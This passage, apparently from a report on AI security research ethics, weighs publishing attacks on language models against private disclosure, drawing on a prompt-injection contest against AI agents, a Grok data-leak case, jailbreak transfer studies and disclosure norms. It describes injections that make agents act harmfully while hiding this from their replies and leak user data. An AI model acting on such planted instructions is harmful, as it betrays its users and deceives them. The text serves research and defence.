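The pressure has to make a substantial difference. If publication would prevent a share c of the harm and private notice would prevent a share p, publication is better only when 80(1 − c) < 60(1 − p). If the developer ignores private reports completely, p is zero and publication still has to prevent more than 25% of the harm. It has to prevent more than 40% if private notice would prevent 20%, and more than 62.5% if private notice would prevent 50%.

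The threshold also depends on how many attackers already know. If K attackers know and publication adds A more, it reduces harm compared with silence when

c > A / (K + A)

If 200 attackers already know about an attack and publishing it brings in 20 more, a fix that prevents just over 9% of the harm is enough for publication to help defenders more than attackers. If only 5 already know, the fix has to prevent more than 80%.

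The value of c depends on how soon the fix arrives, what share of attacks it blocks and how many of the affected products it reaches. Suppose the harm would be spread evenly over 100 days, and the fix arrives on day 30 and blocks 60% of attacks. It prevents 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of the harm, which is above the 25% threshold. But if half of the harm happens on other companies' products and the fix never reaches them, it prevents only 21%, which is below the threshold, and publication has made things worse.

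The example treats all attackers as equally harmful, but the sixty who found the flaw early may be more skilled than the twenty who read about it, which would lower the threshold. It also assumes that attackers give up when a fix blocks them, although some would look for another flaw.

### Would attackers find it anyway?

A week after Carlini published his model-copying attack, someone else published it too, which suggests that K can be large. The results of a contest run by Gray Swan are more mixed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 464 people tried to hijack AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. An attempt succeeded only if a hidden instruction made the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final reply. The participants made about 272,000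 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

The researchers then looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three different scenarios, and found five. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, which between them worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the other groups also had a single contributor each, and the remaining group had nine.

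Hundreds of people apparently failed to find the most widely useful attack in a contest that lasted about three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. The researchers grouped attacks by how similar the texts were, so they may have missed people who had the same idea but worded it differently. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that someone else will soon think of any good attack. The nine people behind the fifth group may also have started from techniques that earlier researchers had published, in which case publication partly explains how they found their attack.

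Whether attackers "already know" about an attack may depend on the level of detail. Many people know that a model can mistake part of a web page for an instruction, but far fewer know a particular wording that works on nine models. Explaining the general weakness in a paper may therefore enable almost no new attackers, while printing the wording may enable many.

### Can the readers use it?

Some attacks on language models take skill. HotFlip requires access to the model's parameters and some programming, although a library such as TextAttack reduces the work. A finished prompt injection is easier to use because anyone can copy and paste it.

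Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again. Many failed the second time, even on the model they had originally worked on, because the same input doesn't always produce the same output. But on the Claude and GPT models, and on several weaker ones, at least half of the attacks that had worked on a model worked on it again. Someone who reused an attack without understanding the method would therefore have a fair chance of success.

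The contest participants could read the conversation that came before their hidden text, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A real attacker would have to find out or guess both, so some people who copy a published attack would fail.

Researchers can also choose what to publish. Dziemian and colleagues released their testing software but withheld nearly all of the attack texts. They published only 95 attacks, which worked on Qwen, a model anyone can download, and on none of the closed commercial models. They gave each company the attacks on its own models and gave the full set to government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Other developers can ask to have a model tested on the full set. In the calculation, this keeps A small while giving the largest companies most of what they need to raise c.

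It doesn't reduce A to zero, because the people who wrote the attacks still know them and could use them despite the release policy.

### How quickly attackers act

The best data on how quickly attackers use published flaws come from ordinary software. The security company Rapid7 (2026) measured how long after publication serious flaws entered a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. In its latest annual report, the median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0, and the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5. The mean is much higher because a few flaws enter the catalogue long after publication.

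Attackers exploit only a small minority of published flaws. Rapid7's summary of the same report, *Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* (2026), counts 146 exploited flaws in 2025 among about 18,100 rated high or critical, or 0.8%, up from less than 0.1% in 2022. The five-day median covers only the exploited flaws.

For most flaws, publication seems to add few or no attackers. When attackers do want to exploit a flaw, defenders have very little time. In the example where the fix arrives on day 30, newcomers who need five days to get started would have 25 days to attack before the fix.

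These figures can't replace A in the formula. The catalogue gives the date an agency listed the flaw, which may be well after the first attack. Some attackers also use a flaw before anyone publishes it, so they can't have learned it from the publication. The older finding that Lent and colleagues cite, that attackers exploited more than half of the flaws within a day, covers only widely exploited flaws, so the two reports together don't show a trend.

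Defenders of language models may have even less time to respond than defenders of other software, because attackers often have to write a program to exploit a published software flaw, while a published prompt injection is ready to use. On the other hand, fooling a chatbot often gains an attacker nothing, while an attacker who breaks into a company's servers can steal its data or hold it to ransom.

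### Does a fix exist?

Fixing a software bug usually stops the old attack from working, but a new version of a language model may only make an attack less reliable. When Dziemian and colleagues tried their 2,679 attacks on two Gemini models, the attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

If attackers only reused those attacks, the upgrade would prevent about 64% of the harm, since 16 is 36% of 45. But the comparison probably overstates the improvement, because the researchers selected some of the attacks for having fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for fooling Gemini 3 Pro. They also don't say whether Google trained the newer model on attacks of this kind, so the improvement may not be a response to anyone's disclosure.

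Attackers would also write new attacks. On every model in the contest, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Developers can train a model on the attacks they know about, but that often gives little protection against other attacks.

If working attacks are plentiful, the arguments for and against publishing one are both weaker. Blocking a published attack prevents little harm because attackers can switch to another, and publishing it does little harm because anyone determined enough could have found an attack without it. Publication matters most for an unusually good attack, such as the one that worked in 21 scenarios.

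### One attack, many products

An attack on one language model may also work on models from other companies, whereas a flaw in one company's program usually affects only the people who use that program. Whether an attack works on other models depends heavily on which model it was first used against. In the contest, only 44 of the selected attacks came from successes against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, but these worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that came from successes against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time, but they worked on more vulnerable models 25% to 64% of the time.

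*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same asymmetry in agents that use websites. When an injection hijacked GPT-5 on a task, the other models also failed on it 82.5% of the time on average. Jailbreaks also transfer, though less reliably. *SoK* (2026) compared published jailbreak methods, and the one that transferred best succeeded on other models about 43% of the time.

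All of these models have successors, so the percentages are out of date. The contest may also exaggerate transfer, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another before anyone measured transfer. The general pattern is still plausible, since an attack that gets past strong defences should usually get past weak ones.

Transfer makes publication more dangerous, because a single paper can put the users of many products at risk. A fix from one company protects only its own customers, which is how c fell from 42% to 21% in the example. But transfer also makes it less useful to notify one company privately, since its competitors don't learn that they need a fix. Notifying every developer is realistic when there are a dozen large ones, but much less realistic for the thousands of companies that build products on downloaded models.

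Among defenders, small companies and university groups gain the most from publication. As Lent and colleagues point out, most researchers in language model security have limited resources, and shared code lets them study an attack without rebuilding it first. More people working on a problem may also find a better fix than the developer would have alone.

The asymmetry suggests publishing in full the attacks that beat only weak models, since they are fairly safe to release and still let researchers test defences. Attacks that beat the strongest model are the most useful to both attackers and defenders, so notifying developers privately is most valuable for those. Publishing the 95 attacks on Qwen fits this rule, but it puts people who use Qwen or another weak model at some risk.

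### What developers do with private reports

Reporting a flaw privately works only if someone reads the report and acts on it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the public policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting a flaw and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among the companies that develop the models themselves, only 8% had no channel, and about half mentioned AI.

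Companies that mention a type of flaw don't always accept reports about it. Of 14 policies that mention prompt injection, 10 accept reports of it, but only 3 of the 11 that mention jailbreaks accept reports of those. Google's explanation is that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who attempts it, and that preventing jailbreaks entirely "may be completely infeasible". OpenAI likewise says in its policy that some problems "cannot be fixed directly".

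A policy doesn't show what happens to a report. A company may refuse to pay for jailbreaks and still use what it learns from them in training, and several companies, including Google, have separate channels for problems that their main programmes exclude. A report can also lead to little action. Piao and colleagues mention researchers who reported one text attack to several commercial providers. They received little response, and most of the providers had not fixed the problem at that time.

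The security company Adversa AI found that a specially prepared web page could make Grok, xAI's chatbot, send the user's personal data and conversation to an attacker. According to Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History*, Adversa told xAI on 3 June 2026 and could still reproduce the leak on 19 August, 77 days later. On 20 August, Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* reported that Grok was still leaking the data.

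Gridinsoft stresses that this was a controlled demonstration, not a confirmed mass breach. But private notice seems to have prevented nothing during those 77 days, which is the p = 0 case in the calculation. Users didn't know about the risk, so they couldn't protect themselves by keeping Grok away from unfamiliar web pages.

xAI had been in a similar disagreement before. In December 2024, Willison's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* quoted a researcher who had privately reported several flaws to the company and answered its questions for weeks. xAI closed every report as "Informational", which the researcher gave as the reason for going public.

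Both cases support the argument that private notice sometimes isn't enough, but they don't establish that publicity works better. The August articles appeared while the flaw was still open, so they can't show whether the attention led to a fix. The cases are also unrepresentative, because flaws that companies quietly fix within a week seldom make the news. OpenAI had already fixed the flaw that let Carlini copy part of a model when he disclosed it publicly.

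The August flaw also illustrates the argument about other defenders. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that the same method had got past safety rules in Google's Gemini. Even a quick fix from xAI would have protected only Grok's users.

A fix might not have solved the underlying problem either. Ars Technica argues that developers keep adding guardrails against particular attacks because the root cause of prompt injection remains unsolved. If so, publicity may lead developers to add the next guardrail sooner, but pressure won't produce a complete fix while nobody knows how to make one.

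### Secrecy and delay

Critics of withholding research often call it "security through obscurity", meaning that a system is safe only as long as attackers don't know how it works. The objection comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Enemies eventually learn how a cipher works, and replacing a key is easier than replacing the whole system.

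The objection to keeping a flaw in a language model secret is that secrecy doesn't stop an attacker who discovers the flaw independently, and it gives everyone else false assurance. A hospital or bank may then use the model less carefully than it should.

Shevlane and Dafoe discuss the objection in connection with GPT-2 and with Grover, a model that can both write fake news and help detect it. The principle is good advice for system designers, who can choose a design that doesn't depend on secrecy. Someone who finds a flaw in a system that millions of people already use faces a different decision. If nobody can repair the system, announcing the flaw doesn't improve it.

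Keeping a vulnerability quiet until it is fixed is easier to justify when the people at risk know about it. A homeowner with a broken lock should have it repaired without advertising the problem, and can hide the valuables in the meantime. Grok's users didn't know they had anything to hide, so the argument for keeping quiet is weaker in their case.

Keeping an attack secret can prevent harm even if the secrecy is temporary. In the invented example, suppose that the harm would be spread evenly over a year, that no fix is possible, and that someone else will publish the same attack in three months. Withholding the attack until then would stop the twenty newcomers from using it for a quarter of the year, which would prevent 5 units of harm.

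Now suppose publication would lead to an immediate fix that prevents half of the harm, and nobody has told the developer privately. During those three months, the sixty attackers who already know would do 15 units of harm without publication, while all eighty would do 10 with it. Waiting would add 5 units of harm instead of preventing 5. A short delay, like permanent secrecy, is worthwhile only if the fix would prevent less than 25% of the harm.

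The comparison changes if a developer who receives private notice uses the three months to work on a fix, while the number of attackers stays at sixty. If the fix is complete, the researcher can publish without causing further harm. If it blocks only 60% of attacks, publication gives twenty more people an attack that still works 40% of the time, causing 8 units of harm over a year. Publication is then justified only if the benefits to other defenders are larger than that.

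How long an unpublished attack will stay secret is hard to predict. Carlini's model-copying attack probably wouldn't have stayed secret for long, but a flaw in his university's enrolment software apparently stayed hidden for four years. More people probably look for flaws in a popular model than in one university's software, so flaws in popular models may be rediscovered sooner, although the most effective attack in the contest had only one discoverer.

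### What nobody has measured

Nobody appears to have measured how many attackers know about a flaw in a language model before a researcher publishes it. The contest measured something similar among volunteers competing for prize money, but criminals have different skills and don't submit their discoveries.

The number of attackers that a publication adds is also unknown, but the companies that run the models could estimate it by searching their records for the attack and comparing how often it appeared before and after publication. Some of the increase would come from curious readers and other researchers, so the companies would also have to check what each person was trying to do to avoid overcounting attackers.

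Measuring how much publicity improves a fix is even harder. Comparing how quickly developers fix flaws after publication and after private notice could be misleading. Researchers often publish because a developer hasn't responded, so more of the published flaws would be difficult to fix or belong to unresponsive companies. This could make publicity look useless even if it helped. Choosing publication dates at random would avoid this problem, but it would leave some users uninformed for the sake of the experiment.

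Language models also lack a public record like the one Rapid7 used, which gives the dates when each flaw was published and when an agency listed it as exploited. Such a record would roughly indicate how long developers have to respond and whether the five-day median for software is too long or too short for a prompt injection that anyone can paste.

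## How researchers and institutions weigh benefit against harm

Researchers have to decide whether to publish an attack before anyone knows how many people would misuse it or how well developers would fix the flaw. Nobody can put real numbers into the break-even calculation, so researchers, conferences and companies mostly rely on simpler methods: ethics statements, checklists, coordinated disclosure and restricted release. Marginal-risk assessment is closer to the break-even calculation, but it needs evidence that few researchers collect.

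### Ethics statements

Conferences increasingly require an ethics statement, in which researchers describe whom their work could hurt, what they did to reduce the risk, and why they decided to publish. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compares the 2026 rules of six computer security conferences. USENIX Security and IEEE Security & Privacy require a separate ethics section in every paper. USENIX also expects authors to identify everyone the work affects, weigh the harms, and list any harm they have not reduced. Two other conferences give authors only a sentence or two of guidance. All six can reject a paper that doesn't comply.

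Four of the six refer authors to the Menlo Report, a set of American guidelines from 2011 that adapted medical research ethics to computing. Its principles are respect for persons, beneficence (weighing harms against benefits), justice, and respect for law and the public interest. The US Department of Homeland Security has since archived the report without replacing it.

The main weakness of an ethics statement is that the people who write it want to publish, and they often write it after finishing the work. Reviewers also can't easily check it. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 security researchers, many of whom also review papers, for *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*. One doubted that a reviewer can tell whether research was ethical, and added, "You can determine if they address the ethics issues in their write-up."

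A university ethics board can give a more independent opinion, but most boards look for risks to people who take part in a study. In a well-known case, researchers tested whether they could get flawed code into Linux, the open-source operating system, without its maintainers' consent. When peer reviewers told the researchers to consult their ethics board, the board decided the study didn't involve human subjects. A leading conference accepted the paper, but the researchers withdrew it after widespread criticism. An attack on a text classifier is even less likely to concern a board, because usually nobody takes part in the experiment.

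### Dual-use checklists

*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use as the deliberate use of code, data, models or other research products to cause harm, when their makers intended none. The definition excludes unintended harm, such as a translation program reproducing gender stereotypes. It also excludes work whose main use is harmful, and the paper gives the example of software that predicts whether someone will commit another crime.

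This definition of dual use depends on what the researchers intended. They built TextFooler to test models, so the definition covers a spammer who uses it to get past a filter. Adversarial attacks still fit the definition a little awkwardly, since all TextFooler does is make classifiers fail.

Censorship is harder to classify under Kaffee and colleagues' definition of harm, which focuses on violence. They distinguish violence from sanctions, which are penalties that people in power consider justified. A government that uses a better text classifier to find and punish people who write "May 35th" might describe the punishment as a sanction. However, their checklist includes a question about government surveillance, so it covers at least part of this case.

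The definition and checklist are based on a survey of people who work in language processing, which ran from April to June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Of 256 participants, 48 completed it. Among respondents, 77% said dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevented misuse of their work, 31.8% said they took no steps, the most common answer. Another 22.7% tried to choose tasks that were hard to misuse. Only 37.5% felt positive about the support they got from their institutions.

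The researchers did not choose the 48 respondents at random, and people who care about misuse were probably more likely to finish a survey about it. Even with a random sample of that size, the 77% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Only four respondents were based in Asia or Africa. The results are better evidence of a gap between concern and action among these respondents than of how common that gap is in the field.

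The checklist has eight questions:

- Did the researchers state the intended use of what they created?
- Could anyone use it for surveillance by companies or governments?
- Could anyone use it for military purposes?
- Could anyone use it to harm or oppress people, particularly marginalised groups?
- Could anyone use it to manipulate people, for example by spreading disinformation?
- Did the researchers use the resources available to them to limit misuse?
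- Did their institution give them ethics training that covered misuse?
- Did an ethics board review the work for dual use and approve it?

Lent and colleagues object that security researchers would typically answer "yes" to the questions about military use, oppression and manipulation. A team that slightly improves a synonym attack on film-review classifiers and a team that finds a reliable way to hijack hospital chatbots could both imagine a harmful use. Both would answer "yes", so their answers wouldn't show that the chatbot attack is far more dangerous.

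The objection doesn't apply to the questions about training, resources and review, but those questions measure how careful researchers are rather than how dangerous an attack is. Kaffee and colleagues present the checklist as a starting point for discussion, and it may work well as one, because it makes researchers who have never thought about surveillance consider it at least once. To decide whether to publish, though, researchers need to know how much easier their work would make the harm.

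### What researchers report in practice

Lent and colleagues also examined 80 peer-reviewed papers, published between 2019 and 2024, on attacks against language models and defences against those attacks. They found no discussion of ethics in 41 of the papers, and none of the 80 reported coordinated disclosure. For 36% of the papers, no usable code was publicly available because the authors had released none, the link was broken or the folder was empty.

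Lent and colleagues also count it as a failure when researchers don't release their code, because missing code slows defenders more than criminals. This is in tension with the call to minimise harm, and they leave researchers to decide case by case. They say researchers who think their code is too dangerous to release should explain why and consider whether to publish the attack at all.

Some researchers may have contacted developers without saying so in their papers. Many of the papers covered attacks on old, freely available models such as BERT, or on models the researchers had trained themselves, so there was sometimes little to disclose. But papers on newer commercial models didn't mention disclosure either.

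Sri Ramulu and colleagues reviewed all 1,154 papers from four leading security conferences in 2024 and found no discussion of ethics in 839, or 73%. This is higher than the 51% for language models, but the two samples differ. Every paper in the language-model sample concerned attacks or defences, whereas most of the 839 papers contained theory, proofs, system designs or general methods for finding flaws, and didn't report a specific flaw or involve human subjects.

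In the security review, 257 papers (22%) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities, though many of the others had no vulnerability to disclose. Established rules seem to affect what researchers write. Of the 116 papers involving human subjects, 102 (88%) discussed ethics, compared with about 21% of the rest. Researchers who study people usually need approval from an ethics board, so they already have to think about ethics.

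Happe and Cito reviewed 54 papers on offensive agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out the steps of breaking into a computer system. These agents mostly attack ordinary computers rather than language models, but researchers face a similar decision about publication. Of the papers reviewed, 57% recognised that others could misuse the work, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against misuse, such as restricting access or advising defenders on how to detect such agents.

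By contrast, 91% described how they contained their own experiments, for example by running the agent in an isolated environment. Containment protects the laboratory and its neighbours but doesn't stop someone from downloading the agent and using it elsewhere.

In nine papers, researchers bypassed a model's safeguards to make it cooperate, and none reported telling the company behind the model. Happe and Cito think researchers see the bypass as a routine step rather than a finding worth reporting. The practice goes back to the field's two earliest papers, one of which Happe and Cito wrote.

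| | Lent and colleagues | Sri Ramulu and colleagues | Happe and Cito |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed | 80 on language model security | 1,154 on all computer security | 54 on offensive agents |
| No discussion of ethics | 51% | 73% | 31% |
| Disclosure to developers | None declared | 22% mention it | One flaw reported, but none of nine safeguard bypasses |
| Weighing harm and benefit | Not counted | 14% discuss balancing or reducing risks | 7% explicitly weigh them and state a decision |

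Writing more about ethics doesn't necessarily make researchers more cautious. Among the offensive-agent papers, 70% of those that released code or prompts acknowledged dual use, compared with 44% of those that released neither. The reviews also leave out research that was never done. Several of Sri Ramulu and colleagues' interviewees had dropped ideas because they couldn't find an ethical way to test them.

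Researchers can also overlook the people who would gain or lose the most. English appeared in 97% of the papers that Lent and colleagues reviewed, and only one paper covered a language with very few digital resources, Tibetan. Attackers can use such languages to get around a model's safeguards, so a weakness in one language can endanger everyone. Researchers who study these languages have to decide whether to ask the communities that speak them for consent first. Asking shows respect but delays fixing any weakness.

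### Telling the developer first

Coordinated disclosure gives researchers clearer instructions than an ethics statement or a checklist. Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the model's developer 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper. If the model is free to download, researchers can email its developers or post a report on the site that hosts it.

Disclosing an attack privately before publishing it works less well when the attack affects many models. Researchers can use a program to test an attack on 50 models overnight, but they have to discuss the results with each developer themselves. Even when there is only one developer, a 90-day deadline may allow enough time to change a few lines of code but not to retrain a large model. The developer may then have to warn users or restrict a feature instead of removing the flaw.

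A developer can also learn about a flaw through peer review. Lent and colleagues describe a scenario, taken from earlier work on security ethics, in which a software company employee reviews an anonymous paper and finds that it describes a serious flaw in the company's product. Telling the employer would protect users but break the confidentiality of peer review. Researchers can spare the reviewer this choice by contacting the company before they submit their paper.

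### Releasing work in stages or to selected people

Researchers can also release only some parts of their work. A paper on a text attack might include a general description of the weakness, measured success rates, the code and a list of successful attack texts. In a staged release, researchers publish more over time, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. In a restricted release, they share the most dangerous parts only with people they have vetted, as the researchers behind the Gray Swan contest did.

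A staged release only delays harm unless something useful happens between the stages, such as a fix or a search for signs of misuse. Restricted release requires someone to decide who gets access, and small companies and unknown researchers may struggle to prove they can be trusted. Scientists without the code also can't easily check the results.

Few researchers working on offensive agents report deliberately restricting access to their work. Happe and Cito found that 39% of the papers they reviewed came with public code, and another 11% printed offensive prompts. Only 7% reported withholding the code or limiting access for security reasons. The remaining 43% didn't state whether the code was available.

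### Counting only the added harm

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose judging the release of a model by its marginal risk. This is the harm people could do with the model beyond what they could already do with existing tools. They designed the method for models that anyone can download, but researchers can use the same steps for a published attack:

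1. Describe the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without the release.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the release would add to the harm.
5. Consider how easily defenders could deal with the added harm.
6. State what is uncertain and what the estimate assumes.

Suppose researchers ask 200 volunteers to get a harmless test message past a spam filter. Half can use anything already online, and 20 of those 100 succeed. The other half also receive the code for a new attack, and 32 succeed. The code raised the success rate by 12 percentage points, so reporting only the 32% would greatly overstate the danger of publishing it.

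Marginal-risk assessment addresses the problem with the checklist by considering how much a publication adds to the risk, not just whether misuse is possible. But it can miss risk that accumulates across publications. If ten papers each raise attackers' success rate by three points, each adds little, but together they raise it by 30 points. The assessment can miss this increase because each publication becomes part of the baseline for assessing the next.

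The evidence needed to estimate marginal risk is often missing. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was insufficient to show how much risk open models added. Low marginal risk also isn't enough reason to publish an attack, because the paper may not help defenders.

### How three papers justify publication

Tramèr and colleagues include a short statement on broader impact in their paper on breaking 13 defences. They report that 12 of the 13 development teams confirmed the results, and they don't believe any product relies on the defences. They accept that someone could use their methods to break another system, but "firmly believe" that the paper will help researchers significantly more than attackers.

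Some websites could use a detector to flag altered posts for human moderators. The attack in *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) adds words to a post so that the detector raises a false alarm while the main classifier still labels the post correctly. Moderators who see many false alarms may stop trusting the detector, and the website may even abandon it. Despite this risk, Rusert released the code, arguing that other researchers can build on the work to develop defences and that the paper already provides a simple one.

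Rusert tested a defence against the RedHerring attack that ignores some of the detector's alarms when the classifier is very confident. On one set of news texts, it raised a detector's accuracy on RedHerring texts from 34.9% to 82.6%, but lowered its accuracy on texts from an ordinary attack from 96.8% to 88.9%. The RedHerring texts were made without knowledge of the defence, so an attacker who adapts to it might do better.

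Rusert also measured part of the possible harm by asking three people to judge whether texts were under attack after seeing the labels from the classifier and the detector. They agreed with the detector on 41% of the RedHerring texts, compared with 87% of unaltered texts. This supports the claim that the attack can damage trust, but it doesn't show how many people would use the attack or how many websites have such a detector.

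Tamber and colleagues provide better evidence of a benefit to defenders, because they tested how well training on attacks protects models. After training, some attacks almost never succeeded, while others worked nearly as often as before. Developers can use those results to decide which protections are worth adding. But the experiments don't measure how many people would learn from the paper how to attack a model, or how much harm they would do.

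All three papers contain measurements relevant to the decision to publish, but none covers both the benefit and the harm. Tramèr and colleagues measured how badly 13 defences failed, Rusert measured how well an attack and a partial defence worked, and Tamber and colleagues measured how much protection training gives. To compare benefit with harm, they would also have needed to estimate how much publication would help attackers and how many developers would use the findings. A detailed estimate might not have been worth the effort for the 13 defences, which apparently protected no real product. It would matter more for an attack on a system that hospitals or banks already use.

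### Bug bounties and legal protection

Bug bounty programmes give researchers a reason to tell a company about flaws before publishing them. The company states which products researchers may test and what kinds of flaws it will pay for. Researchers also gain recognition, for instance through public rankings of people who have reported flaws.

The company still decides which reports to accept. Piao and colleagues found that many companies that mention jailbreaks in their policies don't accept reports of them. A company also has little reason to pay for a report about a weakness it considers impossible to fix, although its customers may need to know about it. Some programmes restrict what researchers can publish, so the public may not learn about the weaknesses they find.

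Researchers who test a system without permission may break the law or the company's terms of use. Under a 2022 US Department of Justice policy, federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Lent and colleagues point out that this is only a guideline. The research may remain unlawful, and a future administration could change the policy. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account.

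Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, propose two commitments for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect their accounts from suspension. This protection matters because a researcher testing safeguards can look like someone trying to misuse the model, and automatic systems may ban both.

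Deciding who acted in good faith is difficult. If the company decides alone, it could withdraw protection from researchers whose findings embarrass it, but if anyone can claim protection, criminals can too. An independent organisation could review researchers' plans in advance, but it would need enough staff to avoid long delays. Even university ethics boards can be slow, and one person interviewed by Sri Ramulu and colleagues described waiting about three months for an answer.

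### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or emergency health care, to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model fail, which the Act calls "adversarial examples".

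These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most capable ones, classed as posing "systemic risk", must carry out and document adversarial testing. A model is in this category by default if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

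The Act gives suppliers a reason to pay attention to published attacks, but it sets no maximum attack success rate. Since long searches defeat almost every text model, regulators will have to decide how much robustness is "appropriate" for each use. The Act also has no rules on when independent researchers should publish, and its testing requirements don't give outsiders a right to test a company's model.

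### An attack on a triage classifier

Suppose a company sells a program for emergency departments. Patients type a description of their symptoms when they arrive, and the program labels each case urgent or routine. A researcher tests a private copy and finds that adding a short phrase, which a doctor would consider irrelevant, makes the program label 70% of routine cases urgent. The same phrase works on two rival products. A patient could use it to avoid a long wait, and a seriously ill patient might then wait longer.

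Suppose a researcher finds a phrase that makes a medical triage program label urgent cases routine. To write an ethics statement, the researcher has to identify everyone affected, including the patients who would wait longer. This could lead the researcher to check whether any ordinary phrases cause the same error. If they do, the flaw could hurt people even when nobody attacks the system, which is a strong reason to fix it. But the statement wouldn't tell the researcher whether to publish the phrase.

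The researcher would probably answer "no" to the dual-use checklist's questions about military use and surveillance and "yes" to its question about causing harm. The answers would be the same for a much worse attack that labelled heart attacks as routine. The checklist would prompt the researcher to ask for an ethics review, though the board might decline to review the experiment because it involved no patients.

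Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher should tell all three companies and offer them up to 90 days to respond before publication. Hospitals may need longer to test an update before they can use it safely. If a company doesn't reply, the researcher can contact the hospitals or a computer emergency response team. Even without a new model, hospitals can protect patients by having a nurse check each label before it changes anyone's place in the queue.

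Under a restricted release, the researcher would publish the 70% success rate and a description of the weakness, but give the phrase only to the companies and hospitals that need it for testing. Other developers could then search for similar phrases in their own products, while patients couldn't copy one from the paper.

To assess marginal risk, the researcher would compare the phrase with what patients can already do. Suppose 20 patients a day exaggerate their symptoms and nurses catch 15 of them, so 5 jump the queue. If the researcher publishes the phrase, those 20 use it instead and another 10 patients join them. Nurses catch only half of the 30, because the descriptions contain no obvious lie. Now 15 patients jump the queue, 10 more a day than before publication. If the companies then block the phrase completely and everyone returns to their earlier behaviour, the added harm falls to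 zero.

The AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the companies would have to take appropriate measures against such inputs. The date might be August 2028 instead if the program counts as a regulated medical device. Until the requirement applies, a hospital could demand similar protection in its contract. A safe harbour would help the researcher if a company threatened to sue over the tests.

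None of these methods supports printing the phrase before the companies have had a chance to respond. If two of them fix the flaw and the third ignores the report, disclosure norms allow the researcher to publish after the deadline, but the marginal-risk estimate still weighs against printing the phrase while the third company's hospitals are exposed. The researcher could warn those hospitals directly and publish everything except the phrase, which would give the hospitals most of what they need to protect their patients.
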